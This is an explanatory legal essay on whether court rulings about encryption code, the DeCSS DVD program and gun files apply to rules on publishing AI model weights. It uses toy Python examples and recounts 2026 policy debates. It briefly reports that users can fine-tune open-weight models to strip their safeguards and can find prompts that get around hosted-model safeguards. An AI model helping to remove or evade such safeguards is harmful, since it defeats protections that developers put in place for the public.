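# Encryption Code, DVD Decryption and 3D-Printed Gun Files as Precedents for Regulating AI Model Weights

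## Why would a rule about model weights raise a free speech question?

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) model turns input into output. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. To keep a dangerous model from spreading, a government might try to stop its developer from posting the weights online. In the United States, this would restrict publication, and the First Amendment to the Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

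Since the 1990s, American courts have heard disputes over encryption programs, a program that unlocked DVDs, and files for printing guns, and several of them treated computer code as speech. Lawyers disagree about whether those rulings apply to model weights. In 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, two advocates of an open internet, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed, arguing in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the code cases do not extend that far.

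### Weights, code and release

A toy example shows how weights differ from code. The Python program below is source code, the form in which people write and read programs. It trains a very small spam filter on four sample messages. Each message comes with three facts (how many exclamation marks it has, how many links it has, and whether the recipient knows the sender) and the right answer, which is whether the message is spam. The program adjusts three numbers whenever its prediction is wrong.

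```python
# exclamation marks, links, known sender (1 = yes)
messages = [[4, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [1, 3, 0], [1, 0, 1]]
is_spam  = [1, 0, 1, 0]
weights  = [0, 0, 0]

for attempt in range(10):
    for message, answer in zip(messages, is_spam):
        score = sum(w * m for w, m in zip(weights, message))
        prediction = 1 if score > 0 else 0
        weights = [w + (answer - prediction) * m
                   for w, m in zip(weights, message)]

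print(weights)
```

It prints this:

```
[2, 1, -2]
```

Those three numbers are the weights. Anyone who knows Python can follow the program line by line, but the weights alone convey almost nothing. A patient reader who has both can work out that exclamation marks and links count towards spam and a known sender counts against it. This quickly stops working as the list of weights grows. Rozenshtein writes that even a skilled engineer cannot parse the weights of a real model without running it or analysing it by computer.

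Weights also do nothing by themselves. Using them takes inference code, a program that loads the weights and applies them to new input:

```python
message = [2, 1, 0]
score = sum(w * m for w, m in zip([2, 1, -2], message))
print("spam" if score > 0 else "not spam")
```

A message from a stranger with two exclamation marks and one link scores 2×2 + 1×1 + (−2)×0 = 5, so the program prints "spam". Changing the three numbers in the brackets would make the same code sort the mail differently.

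Object code is distinct from both source code and weights. A compiler produces it by translating source code into a form that a computer can run. Hardly anyone reads object code, and in that respect it resembles weights. But a compiler makes object code from text that a person wrote, whereas training calculates weights from examples.

Most people use AI through hosted access and never handle the weights. They type a prompt into a website, or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return an answer. The developer can log the exchange, filter it or cut the user off. Releasing the weights openly ends most of that control. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that users can then fine-tune the model, or train it further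 on new data, and that some can use this technique to remove its safeguards. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps a hospital's records private but also hides misuse from the developer. And the developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral, for example, released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could remove it. Users also find prompts that get around the safeguards on hosted models, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

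After reading 332 public comments, the agency said in that report that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

### Four kinds of rule

A government that did decide to act could choose among quite different rules, and the constitutional problem changes with the choice.

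- A ban on publishing makes it unlawful to post certain weights at all.
- A licence before release lets a developer publish only after an official has approved, perhaps on the strength of a safety test.
- A duty to secure unreleased weights requires a developer that has kept its weights private to guard them against theft and leaks. The developer has no wish to publish, so the rule silences nobody in the ordinary sense.
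- Liability for hosts falls on the sites that store weights or link to them, through court orders to take files down or through damages.

### The legal tools

Arguments about code and free speech often confuse coverage with protection. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection is whether it bars a particular restriction on covered speech. Two companies that agree to fix prices do so in words, but antitrust law raises no free speech problem because the agreement is outside the First Amendment's coverage. A political speech through a loudspeaker at three in the morning is covered, but the city can still stop it. So a litigant who persuades a court that code is speech has established coverage but may still lose the case.

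If the First Amendment covers an activity, the test a court applies depends mostly on whether the law restricting it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law, such as a ban on using loudspeakers to talk about elections, singles out speech for its subject or message. It normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law, such as a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night, is one the government can justify without reference to the content of the speech. It normally faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments win many of the cases decided under this test.

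The best-known form of intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1968. David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him under a statute against destroying the cards. The Court assumed that the burning was expressive enough to bring in the First Amendment and upheld the conviction anyway. Where speech and non-speech elements combine in one course of conduct, the Court held, the government may regulate the non-speech element if four conditions hold:

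1. The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

In United States v. O'Brien, the Supreme Court held that a ban on destroying draft cards met all four conditions of its test because the ban helped the draft run smoothly. The fourth condition was that a law restrict speech no more than is essential to the government's interest. The Court later relaxed it, so that a law need not be the least restrictive option as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The test suits disputes about code because code has a functional capability, meaning what it can make a computer do, as well as something to tell a human reader. A government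 will nearly always say that it is regulating only what the code does and has no interest in what it communicates.

A prior restraint is a rule or order that forbids speech before it occurs, such as a requirement to get a licence before publishing. Judges distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, partly because an official can suppress speech by delaying a decision on an application. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

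A facial challenge seeks to void a law for everyone, while an as-applied challenge attacks only its use against a particular person. Facial challenges are harder to win because, in a free speech case, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A developer that failed to overturn a licensing statute on its face could still sue later if an agency refused it a licence.

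Finally, not every well-known court opinion is binding precedent, which is a ruling that lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. The Supreme Court's rulings on federal questions bind every court in the country. A federal court of appeals binds federal trial courts only in its own region, called a circuit. A trial judge's opinion binds no other court, and an appeals court's opinion is no longer binding once the court withdraws it. Judges may still find such opinions persuasive, and in the code cases they often have.

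### What US law forbade in late 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no federal law appears to forbid publishing model weights in general. Other laws, such as those on trade secrets or classified information, could still apply to a particular release.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest that federal regulators came to a general control on model weights. It was issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that a company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more computer operations, a level that the bureau believed no existing model had reached. The rule did not cover published weights, or the weights of any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. The exemption for published weights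 matches the "published exclusion" in US export regulations, which exempts most information and software already made public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes that exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values.

The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but left the text in place. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warned in July 2026 that officials could revive the rule without notice. Instead, the bureau formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in a regulation mostly about chips and data centres, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

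Other federal measures of 2026 restricted access to AI models, or their transfer or use, but not the publication of weights. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The order concerned hosted access, and the weights never left Anthropic. A January rule on chip sales to China requires cloud companies to promise, as a condition of buying the chips, not to transfer weights trained on them. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek off federal civilian systems. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update*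 (2026) notes that the order extends to tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code, but it governs what the government and its vendors use, and DeepSeek remains free to publish.

Federal law alone does not determine what is lawful in each state. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for the most advanced models, and a state may also prohibit narrower categories of model.

China may end up with the stricter rule on weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes China's draft export controls of October 2026, which cover large models above certain technical thresholds but not access through APIs and websites. The June order to Anthropic restricted that kind of access.

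### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The American argument intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the price. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence of improper distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Kratsios's post prompted fears of a ban on open-weight models.

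Industry replied with a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies and organisations signed. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a ban. They argued that open weights widen access and competition, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. Nvidia, which led the campaign, is the dominant maker of AI chips and sells the hardware that all such models run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier and claimed that open ones strengthen safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did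 so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its closed models from cheaper rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would not reach people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he expected it to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale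 distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Neither camp wanted a ban on publishing. The constitutional difficulty lies in mandatory testing. If developers cannot lawfully release a model that fails, the test works as a licence before release. In June, Amodei had already proposed a regime under which governments could block high-risk deployments.

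By December, Congress had enacted no such law. President Trump's June executive order made federal review of advanced models voluntary. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the bill's two sponsors was still rewriting it. Meanwhile, American companies kept adopting the Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a November congressional report which found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American requests in August on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models.

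## What did the encryption export cases decide?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies once did almost all the work on encryption. Academics and programmers began publishing their own methods in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could run strong encryption. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages and did not want such software to spread abroad, so the United States controlled its export under rules broad enough to cover posting a program on the internet.

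The engineer Philip Karn, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each sued the government over those rules. In two of the cases, courts held that source code is speech. None of the three cases produced a lasting decision on whether the rules were constitutional.

### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the State Department controlled encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the export of weapons. Its munitions list included tanks, body armour, radar and software that could keep information secret. Anyone exporting an item on the list needed a licence, and Congress had barred the courts from reviewing the government's decisions to list items. Bernstein also had to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed his lawsuit.

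At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose export rules cover civilian goods with possible military uses. The move did little for authors who wanted to publish encryption code. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher listed ways Commerce treated encryption more strictly than other software. Commerce denied encryption software the exclusion for published material and the exemptions for academic research and for software already available from foreign sources. Posting encryption source code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep people abroad from downloading it.

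The rules let people export printed source code without a licence, but not the same code on a floppy disk. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer, so even a book publisher could not be certain of being exempt.

### Karn's book and Karn's disk

The State Department had made the same distinction between paper and disk, and Karn tested it in 1994. He asked the department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption methods, was subject to export controls. Officials replied in March that it was not. A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code. The department classed the disk as a munition and rejected his last appeal in June 1995.

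Karn sued, arguing that the disk was speech. He said that people could read the source code on a screen and that it contained comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The toy program below illustrates his point, although the encryption methods on his disk were far stronger.

```python
# Replace each letter with the one three places later
alphabet = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"
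secret = ""
for letter in "attack":
    position = alphabet.index(letter)
    secret += alphabet[(position + 3) % 26]
print(secret)
```

The program prints "dwwdfn". The first line is a comment, and deleting it wouldn't change how the program runs. But a programmer could also learn the method from the other lines. The same text explains the cipher to a person and carries it out when a computer runs it.

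A federal trial judge in Washington, Charles Richey, ruled against Karn in March 1996. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the source code and the comments. Karn argued that the disk was pure speech, so the court should apply strict scrutiny. Richey answered that the test depends on the government's reason for a rule, whatever form the speech takes. The government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and had no objection to the ideas on the disk, so he concluded that the rule was content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test.

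Karn's best argument under that test was that the control achieved nothing. He said foreigners could already get the same methods from the internet or Schneier's book, and the National Security Agency could break some of them anyway. Richey refused to consider this. The President had decided that the spread of encryption products would harm the United States, and Richey thought a judge should not second-guess a foreign policy decision.

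He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. Someone who wanted to use the printed code would first have to type it in or scan it, and Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk.

Karn lost mainly because Richey deferred to the President. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would ordinarily have weighed Karn's reasons for doubting that the control served its purpose, but Richey accepted the government's assessment without testing it. No appeals court ever reviewed that part of his ruling. The Commerce Department took over the controls while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

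### Bernstein and Snuffle

Bernstein had a stronger claim to be engaged in scholarship. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle. It was built on a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a usually shorter output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. He described Snuffle in an academic paper with equations and in two programs written in C. He later, in effect, translated the source code into English instructions for programming a computer to do the same thing.

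In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could post Snuffle's source code to an internet discussion group on cryptography (Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the programs or the English instructions. It did not clarify that the paper was free of controls until June 1995, after he had sued. The programs and the instructions remained restricted, so the controls applied even to ordinary English if it was precise enough for someone to program from.

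The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss his lawsuit and held that source code is speech. Brockmeier describes this as the first such ruling and quotes her as seeing no meaningful difference between a computer language and German or French. In December, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules, partly because they singled out encryption software. She ordered Commerce not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but put the order on hold while the government appealed.

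In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. Bernstein had never applied for a licence under the Commerce rules, so Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing system on its face. Supreme Court precedent allowed such a challenge if the system gave officials wide discretion over speech and was closely enough connected to expression.

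The easier issue was how much discretion officials had. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific guidance. Fletcher wrote that this standard was little better than no constraint at all.

The connection to expression was harder to establish. The government argued that source code differs from ordinary writing because it can control a computer. Fletcher replied that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. She called Bernstein's source code "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She did not accept that the code stopped being expressive because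 a computer could also use it. But her holding covered only source code as cryptographers use it, and the majority took no view on object code. She added that much software is surely not expressive.

After allowing the challenge, the majority tested the encryption licensing system against the requirements of *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. The Court overturned his conviction because the censorship system lacked safeguards against delay and abuse.

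| What *Freedman* requires | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| A restraint may last only for a brief, specified period before a court rules. | Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had only to finish "within a reasonable time". |
| A court must be able to review the decision promptly. | No court could review the final decision. |
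| The censor must go to court and prove that suppression is necessary. | The applicant had to seek permission, and officials never had to justify a refusal to a judge. |

The majority therefore struck the system down because of how it operated, and did not say that the government could never stop people from publishing encryption code. A licensing system with firm deadlines, clear standards and quick access to a judge might have survived, which is relevant to any future licence to release model weights. The majority also left open whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral. That question has mattered more since 2002, when the Supreme Court held in a case about park permits that content-neutral permit systems for a public forum do not need the *Freedman* safeguards.

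Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher in the two-judge majority because programmers use source code to communicate with each other, according to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases. But he saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, and suggested that the case might be suitable for the Supreme Court.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded encryption source code as a tool that programmers sometimes show to one another. Most people who obtain encryption software want to encrypt something, he reasoned, so its occasional expressive use should not let one author overturn the controls for everybody. His disagreement was partly about procedure. He would have left Bernstein free to argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, an approach under which an academic might win the right to publish while the controls on everyone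 else stayed in place.

### Junger's website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs and some other items. Officials replied that four programs fell under the encryption controls. They also said he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, although it contained encryption code. An electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

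Junger lost in the trial court in July 1998, when Judge James Gwin held that encryption source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection because what it did overshadowed what it communicated. Venable (1998), the law firm representing Karn in his renewed lawsuit, told the court in Washington that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed Gwin's decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin started from the government's concession that programmers and scholars can use encryption source code to convey ideas about cryptography. Most people cannot read source code, but Martin compared it to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though most of the public cannot read it. The First Amendment covers music, and he saw no reason to treat source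 code differently. The Third Circuit rejected this analogy in 2026, in a case about files for printing guns.

Gwin had counted the code's functional capability as a reason to deny coverage altogether. Martin held that a court should weigh it later, when deciding whether the government's interest justifies the restriction. The government could still win under this distinction between coverage and protection, because Martin wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech.

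Martin also wrote, drawing on *O'Brien* and a later Supreme Court case about cable television, that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will directly reduce them. Richey had refused to ask whether controlling Karn's disk would do any good when the same code was available abroad. A court following Martin would have to ask that question, even if it then gave weight to the government's views on security.

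But Martin never applied the test. The evidence before him did not settle whether national security should prevail, and Junger first had to show that he was entitled to a facial challenge before the court could apply any level of scrutiny. The Commerce Department had also changed its rules after the judges heard argument, so the court sent the case back to Gwin to consider the new ones. The court had held that the First Amendment covers source code, but it did not decide whether Junger could post his without a licence.

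### The rules of 2000 and the end of Bernstein's case

The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people export publicly available source code without a licence. An author had to tell the Commerce Department where the code was posted or send the department a copy. A clarification in 2002 extended the exception to object code made from such source code, according to a reader's correction to Brockmeier's article.

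This removed the main complaint of authors who wanted to put their code online. Export controls on encryption continued, and Martin noted that most electronic encryption software still needed a licence. The change also did not establish that the old system had been unconstitutional, because the government replaced the rules before either appeals court gave a final answer.

By then, the ruling in Bernstein's favor was no longer in effect. The government had asked for a rehearing *en banc*, before a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges, and a majority of the active judges voted to grant it. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered the rehearing and withdrew the original panel's opinion. The larger panel never heard the case. After the rules changed, the Ninth Circuit sent it back to Patel on April 11, 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v.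 U.S. Department of Justice*.

Bernstein continued the case, amending his complaint to argue that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, Anthony Coppolino, a lawyer for the Justice Department, told the court that the government did not intend to enforce several of them in the way Bernstein feared. He said that researchers working together at a conference would not have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm, and that book publishers would not need licences.

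Those promises ended the lawsuit. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a real injury or a credible threat of one. The Clearinghouse records that Patel gave judgment to the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" for a specific activity. She did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional.

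Bernstein's lawsuit continued for three years after the government relaxed its rules and ended in a judgment against him. Some accounts say instead that the parties settled or that the relaxed rules made the case moot, which are understandable mistakes because the rules did change and the government did make promises. EFF's case page stops at the 1999 victory and does not mention that the court withdrew the opinion. Brockmeier reports a second dismissal in October 2003, covering the claims against the State Department, but the Clearinghouse lists only the July judgment. Patel did not rule on the relaxed controls in either account.

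*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, accuses the government of avoiding defeat by relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing is consistent with this, since the transfer to Commerce came shortly before Patel ruled against the State Department's system, and the 2000 rules came before the *en banc* hearing. But the timing does not prove the motive, because American software companies had also lobbied for years against controls that put them at a disadvantage abroad. The encryption cases left no appellate ruling in force on whether the government could require a licence to publish source code. The blog post concludes that *Junger* had become the leading case.

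### Kerr's padlock

Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer crime law, soon criticized *Junger*'s reasoning in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000). Martin had held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Kerr objected that physical objects also convey information about themselves. Someone who takes a padlock apart learns how padlocks work, perhaps more quickly than from any written description. If that were enough for First Amendment coverage, a law restricting padlocks, or almost anything else, would raise a free speech problem.

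This is a good objection to the idea that anything a person can learn from is speech. The best reply is that *Junger* does not depend on that idea. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, with comments and descriptive names that make no difference to the computer. Schneier printed source code in a textbook because it explained his subject more exactly than prose could. Locksmiths can learn from padlocks but do not normally use them to communicate. People do use source code to communicate, as they use musical notation, and a score is still speech even though an orchestra can also follow it as instructions.

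The reply addresses Kerr's objection about coverage but not Nelson's concern about use. Many people who download an encryption program never read its code and simply use it as they would a padlock. The government's interest in controlling that use may be just as strong when the program is distributed as source code. Martin proposed considering this when deciding how much protection the code receives. That seems better than asking whether each person who downloads the code intends to read it, but it means that calling source code speech settles much less than Kerr feared.

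The reply also depends on people actually writing and reading the material in question. It therefore does less for object code.

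## What did the DVD decryption case decide, and why did the code's function matter?

Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* settled whether object code is speech. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, had to decide that in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a dispute over a program that unlocked DVDs. Three judges held that object code can be speech, but upheld an order that forbade a magazine publisher to post the program. They reached both conclusions by separating the information the program conveyed to a reader from what it made a computer do. In their view, Congress had restricted the program only because of what it made a computer do.

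### DeCSS and the law against it

In the 1990s, film studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because buyers could make almost perfect copies and send them anywhere. In 1996, the studios worked with electronics and computer companies to develop an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). A DVD player unscrambles a film by running the CSS algorithm, a mathematical procedure, with a set of numbers called keys. The studios licensed the algorithm and keys to manufacturers, who paid a fee and promised to keep the keys secret. Licensed players showed films but did not let viewers copy them.

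The toy program below unscrambles "dwwdfn", the output of the toy cipher shown earlier.

```python
alphabet = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"
message = ""
for letter in "dwwdfn":
    position = alphabet.index(letter)
    message += alphabet[position - 3]
print(message)
```

The program prints "attack". The procedure is to move each letter back through the alphabet, and the key is the number 3. CSS was far more complicated, but anyone who obtained its procedure and a key could likewise write a program to decrypt a DVD.

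In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took the keys from a licensed player that ran on Microsoft Windows. Johansen was apparently trying to build a player for Linux, an operating system that had no licensed one. His program, DeCSS, copied an unscrambled film onto the user's hard drive. He posted only the object code, but within months hundreds of websites were offering DeCSS, and its source code was available too.

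One of those websites belonged to Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. In November 1999 he posted an article about how CSS had failed. It included the source and object code of DeCSS at the end and linked to other sites that carried the program. He later testified that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like running a story about a picture without printing the picture.

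Eight studios sued him in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress had passed in 1998. The Act prohibits people from circumventing a digital lock on a copyrighted work. It also prohibits them from "trafficking" in the tools for doing so, which includes offering them to the public free of charge. The trafficking ban applies to any technology, product, service or device that fits at least one of these descriptions:

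- Its makers designed it primarily to circumvent a lock that controls access to copyrighted works.
- It has little commercially significant use apart from circumvention.
- Someone markets it for use in circumvention.

Unlike the encryption export rules, the DMCA has no licensing system. It bans trafficking outright and lets copyright owners sue anyone who breaks the ban. Some violations are also crimes.

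### Kaplan's ruling at trial

Judge Lewis Kaplan heard the case in New York without a jury. In January 2000 he ordered Corley to take DeCSS down while the lawsuit continued. Corley complied but kept linking to other copies, a practice he and his co-defendants called "electronic civil disobedience". That August, Kaplan ruled for the studios. He found that none of the Act's exceptions, such as those for encryption research and for making programs work together, applied to Corley. He also considered it irrelevant that Johansen might have wanted a Linux player.

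Corley argued that code is speech whatever it does, and so deserves the strongest constitutional protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York agreed that code is expressive. But he wrote that this does not shield what the code does, just as an assassin's political motive does not shield the killing. He pointed out that computer viruses are also code, and that society must be able to stop people from spreading them. He applied the *O'Brien* test, as Richey had in Karn's case, and upheld the ban.

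A serious objection to comparing code with conduct is that a program on a website harms nobody until someone decides to run it, whereas burning a draft card destroys it at once. Kaplan discussed an article's argument that "functionality" is a stand-in for the harm that later users may do, and that courts which rely on it ignore those users' choices. He accepted that it was a stand-in, but replied that with a program like DeCSS the gap between publication and harm was too small to matter. Someone who wanted to pirate a book used to need a printing press, and the copyright owner could trace the copies back to it. Everyone who downloaded DeCSS could copy films and pass on the program, so piracy could grow exponentially and copyright owners could not stop it at the source.

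This reasoning rested partly on a forecast. Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy. Advertisements for pirated DVDs had multiplied since its release, and websites about compressing films recommended it. Sending a film over a fast university network still took between three minutes and six hours. Kaplan expected faster connections to spread, and he assumed that people will use any program that defeats a digital lock once they can get it.

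Kaplan also knew that an order against Corley could not recall the copies of DeCSS already online. Karn had made a similar point about his disk. Kaplan issued a permanent injunction anyway, partly because he hoped it would deter others from posting such programs.

### Object code as speech

Judge Jon Newman wrote the appeals court's opinion, which builds on Kaplan's. He began by asking readers to imagine a novel written entirely in the 1s and 0s of object code. Few people could read it, but few Americans can read Sanskrit either, and the First Amendment covers a book in Sanskrit. Newman added that, according to undisputed evidence, experienced programmers can read object code and often do. He concluded that whether a work is speech does not depend on how easily people understand it.

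Programs are usually instructions, but Newman answered that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven to follow it. Instructions count as speech because they convey information to a person, and a programmer who reads a program learns how to make a computer do something. They still count as speech if the author also meant a computer to carry them out.

In a footnote, Newman responded to Kerr's objection that a padlock also conveys information about itself. He wrote that code, unlike a padlock, conveys that information in a notation that people read. He conceded that this test might bring most programs within the First Amendment, but he thought this followed from how much information programs convey and was no reason to exclude them.

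The First Amendment's protection of code still had limits. A year earlier, the court had ruled in *Vartuli* that the First Amendment did not protect trading software whose sellers told customers to follow its signals mechanically. Newman likewise treated a programmer's communication with the computer itself as never protected, but he added that code can also carry a message from one programmer to another.

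This part of the ruling goes further than *Junger*, but it depends on evidence, which the studios did not dispute, that programmers read object code. A government that disputed this for a particular kind of file might persuade another court to start from a different premise. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause refused to presume that the First Amendment covers code, and required the person claiming coverage to show that the use in question is expressive.

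Krause cited *Corley* for the idea that some communication through code falls outside the First Amendment. She relied in part on Newman's remark that code still has a non-speech side even though a person has to click before it runs. But Newman had already held that the First Amendment covers code, and he made that remark while deciding how much protection it receives. He treated function as a reason to lower the level of scrutiny. Krause went further and treated purely functional uses of code as outside the First Amendment, so the government need not justify its rule under any level of scrutiny.

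### From function to content neutrality

Corley's lawyers argued that code is no different from a blueprint or a recipe and should get the same legal protection. A group of computer scientists supporting him wrote that code is "as passive as a cake recipe" until a person acts. Newman disagreed because a cook has to read and understand a recipe before it produces anything, whereas a DeCSS user only had to click on an icon. Similarly, someone who doesn't know Python can run the toy program above and read "attack", but they would have to understand the sentence "move each letter back three places" to use it. Newman concluded that code combines speech with a functional capability, and that courts must take account of both.

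Corley argued that the trafficking ban was content-based because it singled out scientific writing about how to get around CSS. If so, strict scrutiny would apply and the studios would probably lose. Newman replied that the Act applied to DeCSS only because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD. He wrote, "That functional capability is not speech within the meaning of the First Amendment." Congress's reason for banning DeCSS had nothing to do with what a programmer might learn from reading it. The ban was therefore content-neutral, and intermediate scrutiny applied.

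Newman compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. The government can ban keys that open jail cells, and a slogan on the key doesn't turn the ban into a rule about speech. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a key still works after the slogan is filed off. The lines of DeCSS that taught programmers how to unscramble a film also unscrambled it, so nobody could remove everything informative and still have a working program.

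A better defence of Newman's conclusion is that the injunction stopped Corley from posting DeCSS but still let him publish his article and explain in English how CSS worked and why it failed. A law aimed at the subject matter would have restricted the article as well.

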